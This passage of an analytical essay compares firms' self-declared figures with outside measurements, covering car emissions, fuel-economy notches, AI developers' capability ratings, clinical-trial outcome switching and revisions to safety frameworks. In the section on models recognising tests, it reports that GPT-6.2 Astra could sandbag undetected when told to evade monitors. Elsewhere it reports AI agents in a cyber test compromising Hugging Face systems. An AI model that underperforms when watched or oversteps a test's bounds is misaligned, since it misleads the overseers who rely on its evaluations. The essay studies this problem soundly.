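Differences between makes are a better guide to individual conduct, but they can also have innocent causes. Among cars other than plug-in hybrids, Toyota had an average gap of 9%, while Renault and Fiat had 26%. Toyota sells many ordinary hybrids, which Díaz and colleagues could not reliably separate from conventional cars in their data, so its low figure may be due to its technology rather than more careful declarations. Volkswagen's gap was about 16%, slightly below average. The data covered newer cars and a different pollutant from those in the diesel scandal, but ranking makes by their CO2 gap would not have put Volkswagen near the top.

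Mercedes's result is harder to interpret. Its plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 614% more than their official value, compared with an average of 401%. Diesel plug-in hybrids have larger gaps than petrol ones, but Mercedes made more than 90% of the diesel ones. When one firm makes nearly all the products of a type, the data cannot separate the effect of the type from the effect of the firm.

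One way to remove the shared part of the gap is to test cars under the official procedure and compare the results with their official values. EU countries now do this with cars already in use. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1907* (2026) reports that Swedish authorities' measurements deviated by 6 grams per kilometre from one manufacturer's certificates. The manufacturer, which the decision does not name, did not appeal. The European Commission applied the deviation to every car in the affected family that was registered in 2024.

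Six grams is much smaller than the gap for plug-in hybrids, but a weak official test cannot explain it if both figures come from that test. A difference of this size can also affect compliance, because two groups of carmakers finished 2024 less than 1 gram below their joint CO2 targets. A 6-gram correction to a seventh of such a group's cars would put it over its target.

### Why comparing firms can miss shared gaming

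A shared gap points to a weak test, and one firm's outlying gap points to that firm. This is a useful starting rule, but it can fail badly when all the firms are gaming. Suppose four carmakers have slightly different gaps because of a weak test, and that shading adds 16 grams to the gap of any maker that does it:

| Gap in grams per kilometre | Nobody shades | Only D shades | Everybody shades |
|---|---|---|---|
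| Maker A | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| Maker B | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Maker C | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Maker D | 10 | 26 | 26 |
| Average | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Furthest above average | B, by 2 | D, by 12 | B, by 2 |

Comparing the makers catches D when it shades alone. When every maker shades, the differences between them are the same as when none does, because subtracting the industry average also subtracts the shading they share. The only trace is an average of 26 instead of 10, which an outsider cannot interpret without knowing how large a gap the weak test alone would cause.

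According to CarAdvice, members of the West Virginia team had already helped expose similar defeat devices in 1998, in heavy-duty engines from Caterpillar and Cummins. In Gujarat, false readings were so common that an honest auditor might have looked like an outlier.

The Gujarat reform solved the problem by changing the incentives while the pollution limits and measurement methods stayed the same. A weak method would have produced the same gap in both groups of plants, so something else must have caused the fall from 29 points to 5. Changing the test, as the EU did for cars, is less informative about motives. It shows how much of the gap depended on the old test, but the gap would shrink whether a carmaker had acted fairly or cynically.

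Distance from the limit can help detect gaming even if every firm is doing it. The US Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4. Official fuel-economy labels create smaller steps because they round to whole numbers. A test that is too lenient in general would raise the ratings of all cars, and there is no reason to expect it to favour those near a step.

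Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers manipulated fuel-economy ratings to just qualify for better treatment under both the tax and the labels. The resulting cluster of ratings just above each threshold would be visible even if every maker did this to the same extent. The cluster does not show whether the cars burned less fuel, since a maker can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon through a small design change or through a favourable test. Measuring cars on both sides of a threshold would help to distinguish the two, because only a design change would improve real fuel economy along with the rating.

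### What made these checks possible

All of these checks dealt with physical quantities. A milligram of dust is the same for an auditor and a college, and neither has to decide what counts as dust, whereas Telegram had to decide who counted as a user. The measurements also had a common unit, so researchers could combine results from different plants or compare makes of car. These advantages are more limited for plug-in hybrids because, although their emissions have the same unit, the official figure also depends on an assumption about how people will use the cars.

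Repeat measurements mattered because individual readings vary a lot. Suppose one road trip typically misstates a car's average emissions by 30% in either direction. If the errors are independent, the average of n trips will typically be wrong by 30% ÷ √n, which is 6% after 25 trips and 3% after 100. A car that emits 15 times the standard is therefore suspicious after a single trip, but it takes thousands of measurements to establish that the average gap rose from 18% to 19%. The West Virginia team could start with three cars because the discrepancy was so large. A later study by ICCT (2014) used 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, covering more than 6,400 kilometres, to describe diesels more generally.

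The testers also did not need the firm's consent. Anyone can buy or rent a car and attach instruments to it, and roadside equipment can measure its exhaust as it drives past. Factories are private, but the colleges in Gujarat had the regulator's support and arrived unannounced. If a plant's managers had known the date, they could have run its pollution controls properly for that day, much as Volkswagen's software did whenever it detected a test.

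Training compute is a physical quantity with a common unit, but a training run happens once, inside a data centre that outsiders cannot enter. Outsiders can test a released model's capabilities as often as they like, but they have no agreed unit for reporting the results.

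## Capability levels declared by frontier developers, compared with outside tests

A capability level is a description in words, so it cannot be measured directly. An outside tester can only give the model the same kinds of task that the developer used and judge whether the results fit the declared level. Developers have published enough determinations since 2025 to try this, although OpenAI's record is much fuller than its competitors'.

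### The main determinations

Most of the entries below come from system cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's ratings for its November models. The entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro relies on ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of Google's document. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards, and Google's alert threshold is an early-warning mark below its Critical Capability Levels. The last column names the outside testers whose results appear later in this section.

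| Date | Model | Domain | Declared level | Stated grounds | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Precaution: Anthropic could not rule out the level | – |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyber | High | Precaution | – |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Cyber | Alert threshold, but not the Critical Capability Level | More capable than its predecessor | – |
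| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Cyber | High | Found flaws and parts of attacks, but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish | Irregular |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber | Critical | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Irregular |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical | High | Above the cut-off in three of four tests | SecureBio |
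| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | Below High | Below the cut-off in a test of debugging research | – |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber | Critical | Among OpenAI's most capable released models for cyber tasks | – |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological and chemical | High | Tests for this level | SecureBio |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | Tests for this level | – |

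GPT-6 Astra's rating for AI self-improvement looks the most like a near miss. OpenAI gave the model 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI reported was below its indicative threshold for High.

A firm that wanted to avoid the High safeguards would report near misses, but so would an honest firm whose models are improving quickly, because one of its models has to be the last to fall short. A series of models that all stopped just below the High level would look suspicious, but OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High less than eleven weeks later. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail and is often harsh about them, gave the company credit for admitting it.

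OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as its first *externally released* model at that level. This wording leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier, and the state laws keep confidential developers' summaries of the risks from internal use.

### From a threat to a rating

Developers use their own judgment at every stage of deciding a model's capability level. OpenAI's biological and chemical rating for Astra is a good example because the card includes most of the numbers.

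OpenAI bases its High level on the threat of a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical weapon. It hypothesizes that a lack of laboratory skills, especially tacit ones learned by doing experiments and finding out why they failed, is a bigger obstacle for such a person than a lack of book knowledge. It therefore tests mainly whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI also uses biological results as the indicator for chemical risk, because biological threats could be more severe. As a result, a model with unusually strong chemical abilities and ordinary biological ones could get too low a rating.

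The next choice is the tests themselves. OpenAI used four:

- 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.
- 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols.
- 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.
- 156 questions about errors in unpublished protocols that scientists had used themselves.

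OpenAI tried several kinds of prompting and supporting software to elicit the model's capabilities, and acknowledged that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a weak elicitation effort was deliberate or merely rushed.

The developer also needs a cut-off. For three of the tests, OpenAI used roughly the experts' 80th-percentile score, and for the tacit-knowledge test it used the experts' most common answers. The expert groups were small. Only 12 people took the test on unpublished protocols, so the 80th percentile is about the third-best score, and a different 12 scientists could have changed the cut-off by several points.

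Astra's safety training also led it to refuse some questions, and a refusal does not show whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper bound. SecureBio excludes refused questions when it scores its own tests. The table shows OpenAI's scores under both methods and under the simplest one, which counts refusals as failures. The scores that exclude refusals are calculated from OpenAI's other two scores, assuming that refused answers earned no credit.

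| Test | Cut-off | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 31% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41% | 43% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 86% | 90% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 57% | 63% |

Astra passes two tests if refusals count as failures, and three under either of the other scoring methods. The third is the tacit-knowledge test, which Astra fails when refusals count as failures because it apparently refused 16 of the 60 questions.

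OpenAI's choice not to count refusals as failures strengthened the evidence for a High rating, which is the opposite of shading. It is also the better choice for a regulator, because otherwise a developer could lower a model's measured capability by training it to refuse more often, even though anyone who got past the refusals could still obtain the knowledge. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so counting refusals as failures would have understated the danger.

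The last step is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI does not publish a rule for how many tests a model must pass. It noted that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, but decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution and added that further laboratory studies might change this. Another developer with the same four results could have waited for those studies before deciding.

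For the Critical level, which concerns new rather than known threats, OpenAI gave Astra four tests of biological prediction. On the three new tests, it also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Astra scored below every cut-off. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus would package, with 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600.

OpenAI called these cut-offs preliminary. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting a threshold was difficult. Both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have exceeded a cut-off of 0.5 on the packaging test. OpenAI had also just retired two older tests for this level. Changing tests can hide a change of standard, but OpenAI reported results on the old ones a final time, and Astra fell far short on both, scoring 0% against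 a cut-off of 30% on one and 11% against 90% on the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that the company used for each determination from those it included only for information. Naming the deciding tests makes it harder for a developer to point to whichever results suit it, but leaves open how much weight each test gets.

### Astra's Critical rating against an outside test

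For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared Astra with the two written conditions for Critical instead of applying a cut-off score. It also ran automated benchmarks, but these had problems. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from its training, and used that to attack the program. OpenAI then built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and found two previously unknown flaws.

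The most important evidence came from two long exercises supervised by OpenAI's own experts, who could intervene for safety and check results but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. In the first, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second exercise, Astra took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

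Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported that Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

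In July, OpenAI said that Sol was not Critical because it could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. Someone with only Irregular's results could have said almost the same about Astra in September. OpenAI therefore declared a higher level for Astra than the outside test alone would have supported.

The two results do not necessarily conflict. Irregular's "fully hardened" targets may have been better defended than OpenAI's "hardened" ones, and OpenAI's experts let the model work for many hours with up to 64 subordinate agents. Still, OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. The first condition of the Critical level requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, and the exercises covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could also have cited Irregular's result. It made neither argument, which is decent evidence that it did not deliberately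 understate the model's capability.

The episode also shows how much an outside result depends on which version of the model the tester receives. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program gives vetted defenders access with some safeguards relaxed. Astra completed 92% of requests to write code proving that a flaw is exploitable with this access, compared with 2.4% without it. A tester using the ordinary public version could honestly conclude that Astra was hardly any use for this work.

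### What a precautionary rating is worth

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied a higher level before they were sure a model had reached it. OpenAI made its August announcement about Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. A firm trying to avoid that level would more likely have kept testing and said nothing until the evidence was overwhelming.

Declaring a higher capability level as a precaution is good evidence of honesty only if a less honest firm would have found it too expensive. Suppose an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and that an honest firm in its position would declare the higher level 90% of the time. If the level requires expensive safeguards, a strategic firm might declare it 30% of the time. Seeing the declaration then raises the probability that the firm is honest from 50% to 75%. If the safeguards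 are already in place, a strategic firm would also declare the level 90% of the time, and the probability would stay at 50%.

Astra's High rating in biology is close to the second case. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 as High in that domain and had the safeguards running, so giving Astra the same rating added little burden. Counting refusals as successes favoured a higher rating, but OpenAI deserves less credit for that choice because the safeguards were already in place.

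The Critical rating in cybersecurity is closer to the first case. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and later delayed parts of the release. But some of the disruption had another cause. AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests had earlier compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that incident, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. An outsider who attributed all of these delays to the Critical rating would overestimate how much the rating slowed OpenAI's work.

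Higher ratings also carry legal risk now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. For example, OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex later led to a dispute over whether the company had complied with the law. This risk makes a precautionary rating somewhat more credible than it was when frameworks were voluntary.

The word "treat" makes declarations harder to compare. OpenAI wrote both that it was *treating* Astra as High in biology and that Astra *reaches* High. A model that has passed a level and a model that might have passed it can therefore carry the same label. If one firm labels doubtful cases High and another waits for proof, the second may declare lower levels for equally capable models, even if both are honest.

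### Does any developer declare lower than its peers?

A fair comparison requires giving models from different firms the same outside test. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes close to this. Excluding refusals, GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% of the virology questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same. The expert baseline was 21.6%. Both models would easily have cleared OpenAI's cut-off for this test.

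Nothing here suggests that Anthropic declares lower capability levels than OpenAI, since it had already applied precautionary safeguards against biological weapons development to the much older Claude Opus 4. The similar scores would need explaining if Anthropic had treated its models as no help to people trying to make such weapons.

SecureBio measured a score of 57.8% on the virology test for a pre-release version of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported 56% with refusals counted as failures and 63% with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio's figure is between the two and close to the 60% that OpenAI's data imply if refusals are excluded. There is no sign that OpenAI understated its score.

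One virology score is not enough to rank models by ability, because an investigator who picked a different test or model variant could get a different ranking even if no one cheated. GPT-6 Astra had SecureBio's highest virology score up to that point, but it scored 61.6% on a test of highly specialized biology, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and specialized knowledge. Four pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62% on virology, a spread as large as the improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

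SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days before it delivered its preliminary findings, and for 18 days before its final report. It chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability. SecureBio found that an early variant with some safeguards switched off refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of evading DNA-order screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. SecureBio could make this useful correction only because OpenAI had given it access.

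METR provides the best-known comparison across firms, its "time horizon". METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A simple version of the underlying curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR found OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks of 25 minutes. Those two points imply a k of about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of success on an eight-hour task.

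The table adds figures for two Anthropic models from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR.

| Model | Developer | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | About 12 hours |

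This ordering is relevant mainly to the automation of AI research, since a long time horizon in software does not mean that a model can help with a pathogen. Even for AI research, it cannot reveal an under-declaration. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High for AI self-improvement in July 2026. Sol came out later than all five models in the table and is probably more capable than any of them, so by OpenAI's standard any of the five could honestly have been rated low. Comparing firms helps only when their models are close to the level in question, and these were apparently still well short of it.

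### Levels that do not line up

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in February 2026, while Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached a cybersecurity alert threshold but no Critical Capability Level. This difference in labels may not mean that Google was slower to admit risk.

OpenAI's High label and Google's Critical Capability Levels are not equivalent. High is the lower of OpenAI's two levels, and OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. Google's levels mark the threats that warrant its strictest treatment, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches one. A model that OpenAI would label High might therefore have extra safeguards at Google without having reached a Critical Capability Level. Nobody can say whether the two companies' models were equally capable without a common cyber test.

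Google added *Tracked* Capability Levels to its framework on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, they trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level. This lower step may turn out to resemble OpenAI's High. Google's declarations from before and after that date are therefore based on different sets of levels.

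Some domains have no counterpart at another developer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has levels for harmful manipulation and for stealth and situational awareness (a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its own circumstances). OpenAI's determinations for Astra cover only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google also combines biological and chemical risks with radiological and nuclear ones, as did Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), so even the domain that looks most similar differs in scope.

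On this evidence, no developer stands out as declaring lower levels than its peers. This is weak reassurance, because all three comparisons could easily have missed a developer that chose the lower level in a close case. In biology, both firms' models are far above the cut-off. In software, the models are far below the relevant level, and in cyber there is no common test.

### Capabilities are getting harder to measure

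More outside testing would help, but the tests are becoming less reliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, and notes that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. At that pace, any fixed set of tasks soon becomes too easy to measure what models can do.

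METR's difficulty measuring Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year shows how this affects a single score. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the difficulty to the test set having few very long tasks, METR having often guessed how long people would need for those instead of timing them, and the model already being able to do most of the tasks. Another METR researcher, David Rein, stressed that the measurement was extremely noisy, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

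The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than 14 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. If a capability level started at a time horizon of ten hours, METR's result would have been compatible with Opus 4.6 being well below that level or far above it. Anthropic could have declared the model below or above the level without contradicting the outside test.

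The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time horizon by ten, so researchers who compare firms should not treat equal ratios as equal gains.

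Harder tasks with clear answers solve only part of this. The levels for AI research also depend on judgement, such as knowing which experiment is worth running, and a computer cannot mark that automatically. Newsroom America describes two of METR's attempts to test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that models still fall short, but they depend on the opinions of the staff who marked them, and other markers might give higher scores.

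Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. OpenAI dropped the two tests it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity because models had become too good at them, and it was considering retiring two of its four biology tests for High. Researchers can no longer use an old test to compare firms' models once every model scores near 100%, and they cannot use a new test to check whether a firm's standard has stayed the same because there are no earlier results to compare with.

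One response is to look at a developer's actual work, as METR did at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. This evidence is closer than any benchmark score to what a capability level for AI research is meant to measure.

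Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, so readers know about the redactions but can't check the conclusions for themselves. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

### When the model recognizes the test

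These comparisons assume that a model performs as well as it can. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, and if it underperforms, its score will understate its capability even though nobody at the company intended that.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, when told to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This doesn't show that the model tends to do so without being told. Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. OpenAI looks for such behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there.

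Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks, but solves only 20% when it recognizes a test, which happens in 40% of runs. Its score will be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. If the capability level starts at 50%, the developer will declare in good faith that the model is below it. In the earlier model of a declaration, this is measurement error (e), not a strategic shift (m). Because the error always lowers the score, repeating the test will not average it out.

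Outside tests do not help much in catching wrong declarations. Volkswagen's emissions software recognized laboratory tests but not road tests, whereas an AI model may recognize an outside test as easily as the developer's. Both tests would then give the same wrong score, and their agreement would make the declaration look well supported.

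## Changing the criterion after the result is known

If a model recognizes tests, retesting it is little help, but a researcher can still examine the standard that the developer applied to the score. In the earlier example, a firm whose model could solve 52% of the tasks had to understate its score to get below the 50% threshold. A firm that writes its own threshold can instead publish the true score and raise the threshold to 55%. Its declaration is then accurate, and no outside measurement will contradict it.

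The firm can also keep the threshold but reduce the duties that apply above it, which makes it less burdensome to declare "above" honestly. In both cases, the evidence comes from comparing what the firm promised before it knew the result with what it promised afterwards. Medical researchers have the most experience with this comparison.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, each at several points in time. If the drug does nothing, each outcome still has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant. With 14 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. A company that could choose its main outcome after seeing the results would therefore have about even odds of being able to report success for a useless drug.

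For this reason, researchers are supposed to name a trial's primary and secondary outcomes in a public registry before the trial starts. Dropping, adding or swapping outcomes later without saying so is called outcome switching.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how well five leading medical journals prevented trial outcomes from being switched. They compared the outcomes reported in all 67 trials that the journals published during six weeks in late 2015 with those in the protocol or registry entry from before each trial began. Of the 97 primary outcomes specified in advance, 76% were correctly reported as primary outcomes. Only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes specified in advance were reported at all. The articles also contained 365 new outcomes that were not identified as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

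Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about every trial with a discrepancy. The responses varied a lot:

| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a correction | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

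The Lancet took an average of 150 days to publish its letters. JAMA and the New England Journal said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned ones they printed. The New England Journal also pointed out that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry, but each comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours.

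COMPare covered only five journals and six weeks. A much larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), combined 70 articles that had checked the primary outcomes of 6,314 studies. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% have at least one in a secondary outcome. The articles' results varied so much that a new article could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes. Many articles also did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so the estimates include some changes that did not mislead readers.

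A discrepancy does not prove gaming either. According to Goldacre and colleagues, eight earlier studies looked at the direction of the changes and found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. Some of the switching in the other trials may have been due to carelessness.

Researchers can edit a registry entry while the trial is running, so it also matters which version is compared with the publication. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 1,746 trials at German university medical centres and found that 23% had changed a primary outcome in the registry after the study started. In 14% of the publications checked in detail, the article matched the latest version of the entry, but the entry had changed along the way. Anyone who checked only the latest version would have concluded that those researchers had kept to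 their plan.

### When a change is justified

The editors of the Annals of Internal Medicine defended changes by arguing that a planned outcome can turn out to be suboptimal or wrong. They wrote that planning in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship". They have a point, since patients gain nothing when researchers insist on an old blood test after a better one becomes available halfway through a trial.

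CONSORT, the reporting standard that COMPare used, allows researchers to change an outcome if they say so in the article and explain why. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted every openly declared change as correct reporting and did not judge the reasons. They objected that authors had declared only about 14% of the new outcomes.

A dated amendment with a reason settles most of the argument over a changed outcome, because readers can see the old outcome, check whether the reason holds up, and find out whether the researchers knew the results when they made the change. In a blinded trial, nobody knows which patients received the drug until the end, so a change made before then cannot be a reaction to the result.

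AI developers have no equivalent of blinding. They test a model repeatedly during training, so long before release they usually have some idea of how it will be classified. A dated amendment shows that the developer did not hide the change, but it seldom shows that the developer made the change without knowing whom it would help.

### Two revisions in the spring of 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, ends with a changelog that covers every version since 2023. One entry dates from shortly before a model release. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires it to protect a model's weights from theft by certain kinds of attacker. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. On 14 May, version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days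 later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard.

In explaining the change, Anthropic said that for chemical and biological weapons it worried mainly about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a technique for bypassing the safeguards than from a stolen copy. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of theft. For the automation of AI research, it was concerned about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which can happen without anyone stealing the weights. On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

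These reasons are specific enough to argue with, which is more than most companies provide. One could object that a valuable model attracts thieves for many reasons, and that a stolen copy may end up with the people the safeguards were meant to stop. But Anthropic does not explain in the changelog why it made the change that week, or whether its security already met the older standard. The launch depended on the revision only if security fell short of that standard, in which case Anthropic would otherwise have had to add protections or delay the release.

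Anthropic may deserve less credit for applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution. The level required less security than it had two weeks earlier, so adopting it voluntarily may have been easier.

In an earlier revision, version 2.1 of 31 March 2025, Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its stated reason was that capability thresholds do not naturally come in tidy groups. Under the old commitment, the tests for ASL-4 would have been due at about the time Opus 4 reached ASL-3.

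OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, a day before it released the model o3. In its announcement, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI's reason was that risk depends partly on what its competitors release.

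Fortune (2025) reported that the clause could extend even to models that OpenAI considered a critical risk, whereas the company had previously said it would not release anything above "medium". The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and the new policy also requires safeguards before a High model can be released. The clause on rivals is the more important change because it allows the duty attached to a level to fall without any change in the model or the text.

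If several developers adopt such clauses, they could relax their safeguards together. Comparing firms with one another would not reveal this, just as comparing carmakers fails if they all cheat by the same amount, but the change would still show up when each firm's current text is compared with its earlier text.

### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of what these documents commit companies to do. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and supported the score with a quotation and an explanation. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored each section and two others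 checked the results for consistency.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores do not just reflect an impossible standard. But the benchmark was deliberately ambitious, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

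Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, appeared about two months before Gemini 3 Pro. Stelling and colleagues found that it was less specific than version 2.0 in several places:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research | "Substantially accelerating" progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates |
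| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One general definition |
| Updates to the safety argument | Will follow from further testing | May follow if monitoring makes them necessary |
| Rivals | No provision | The company may take into account how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models |

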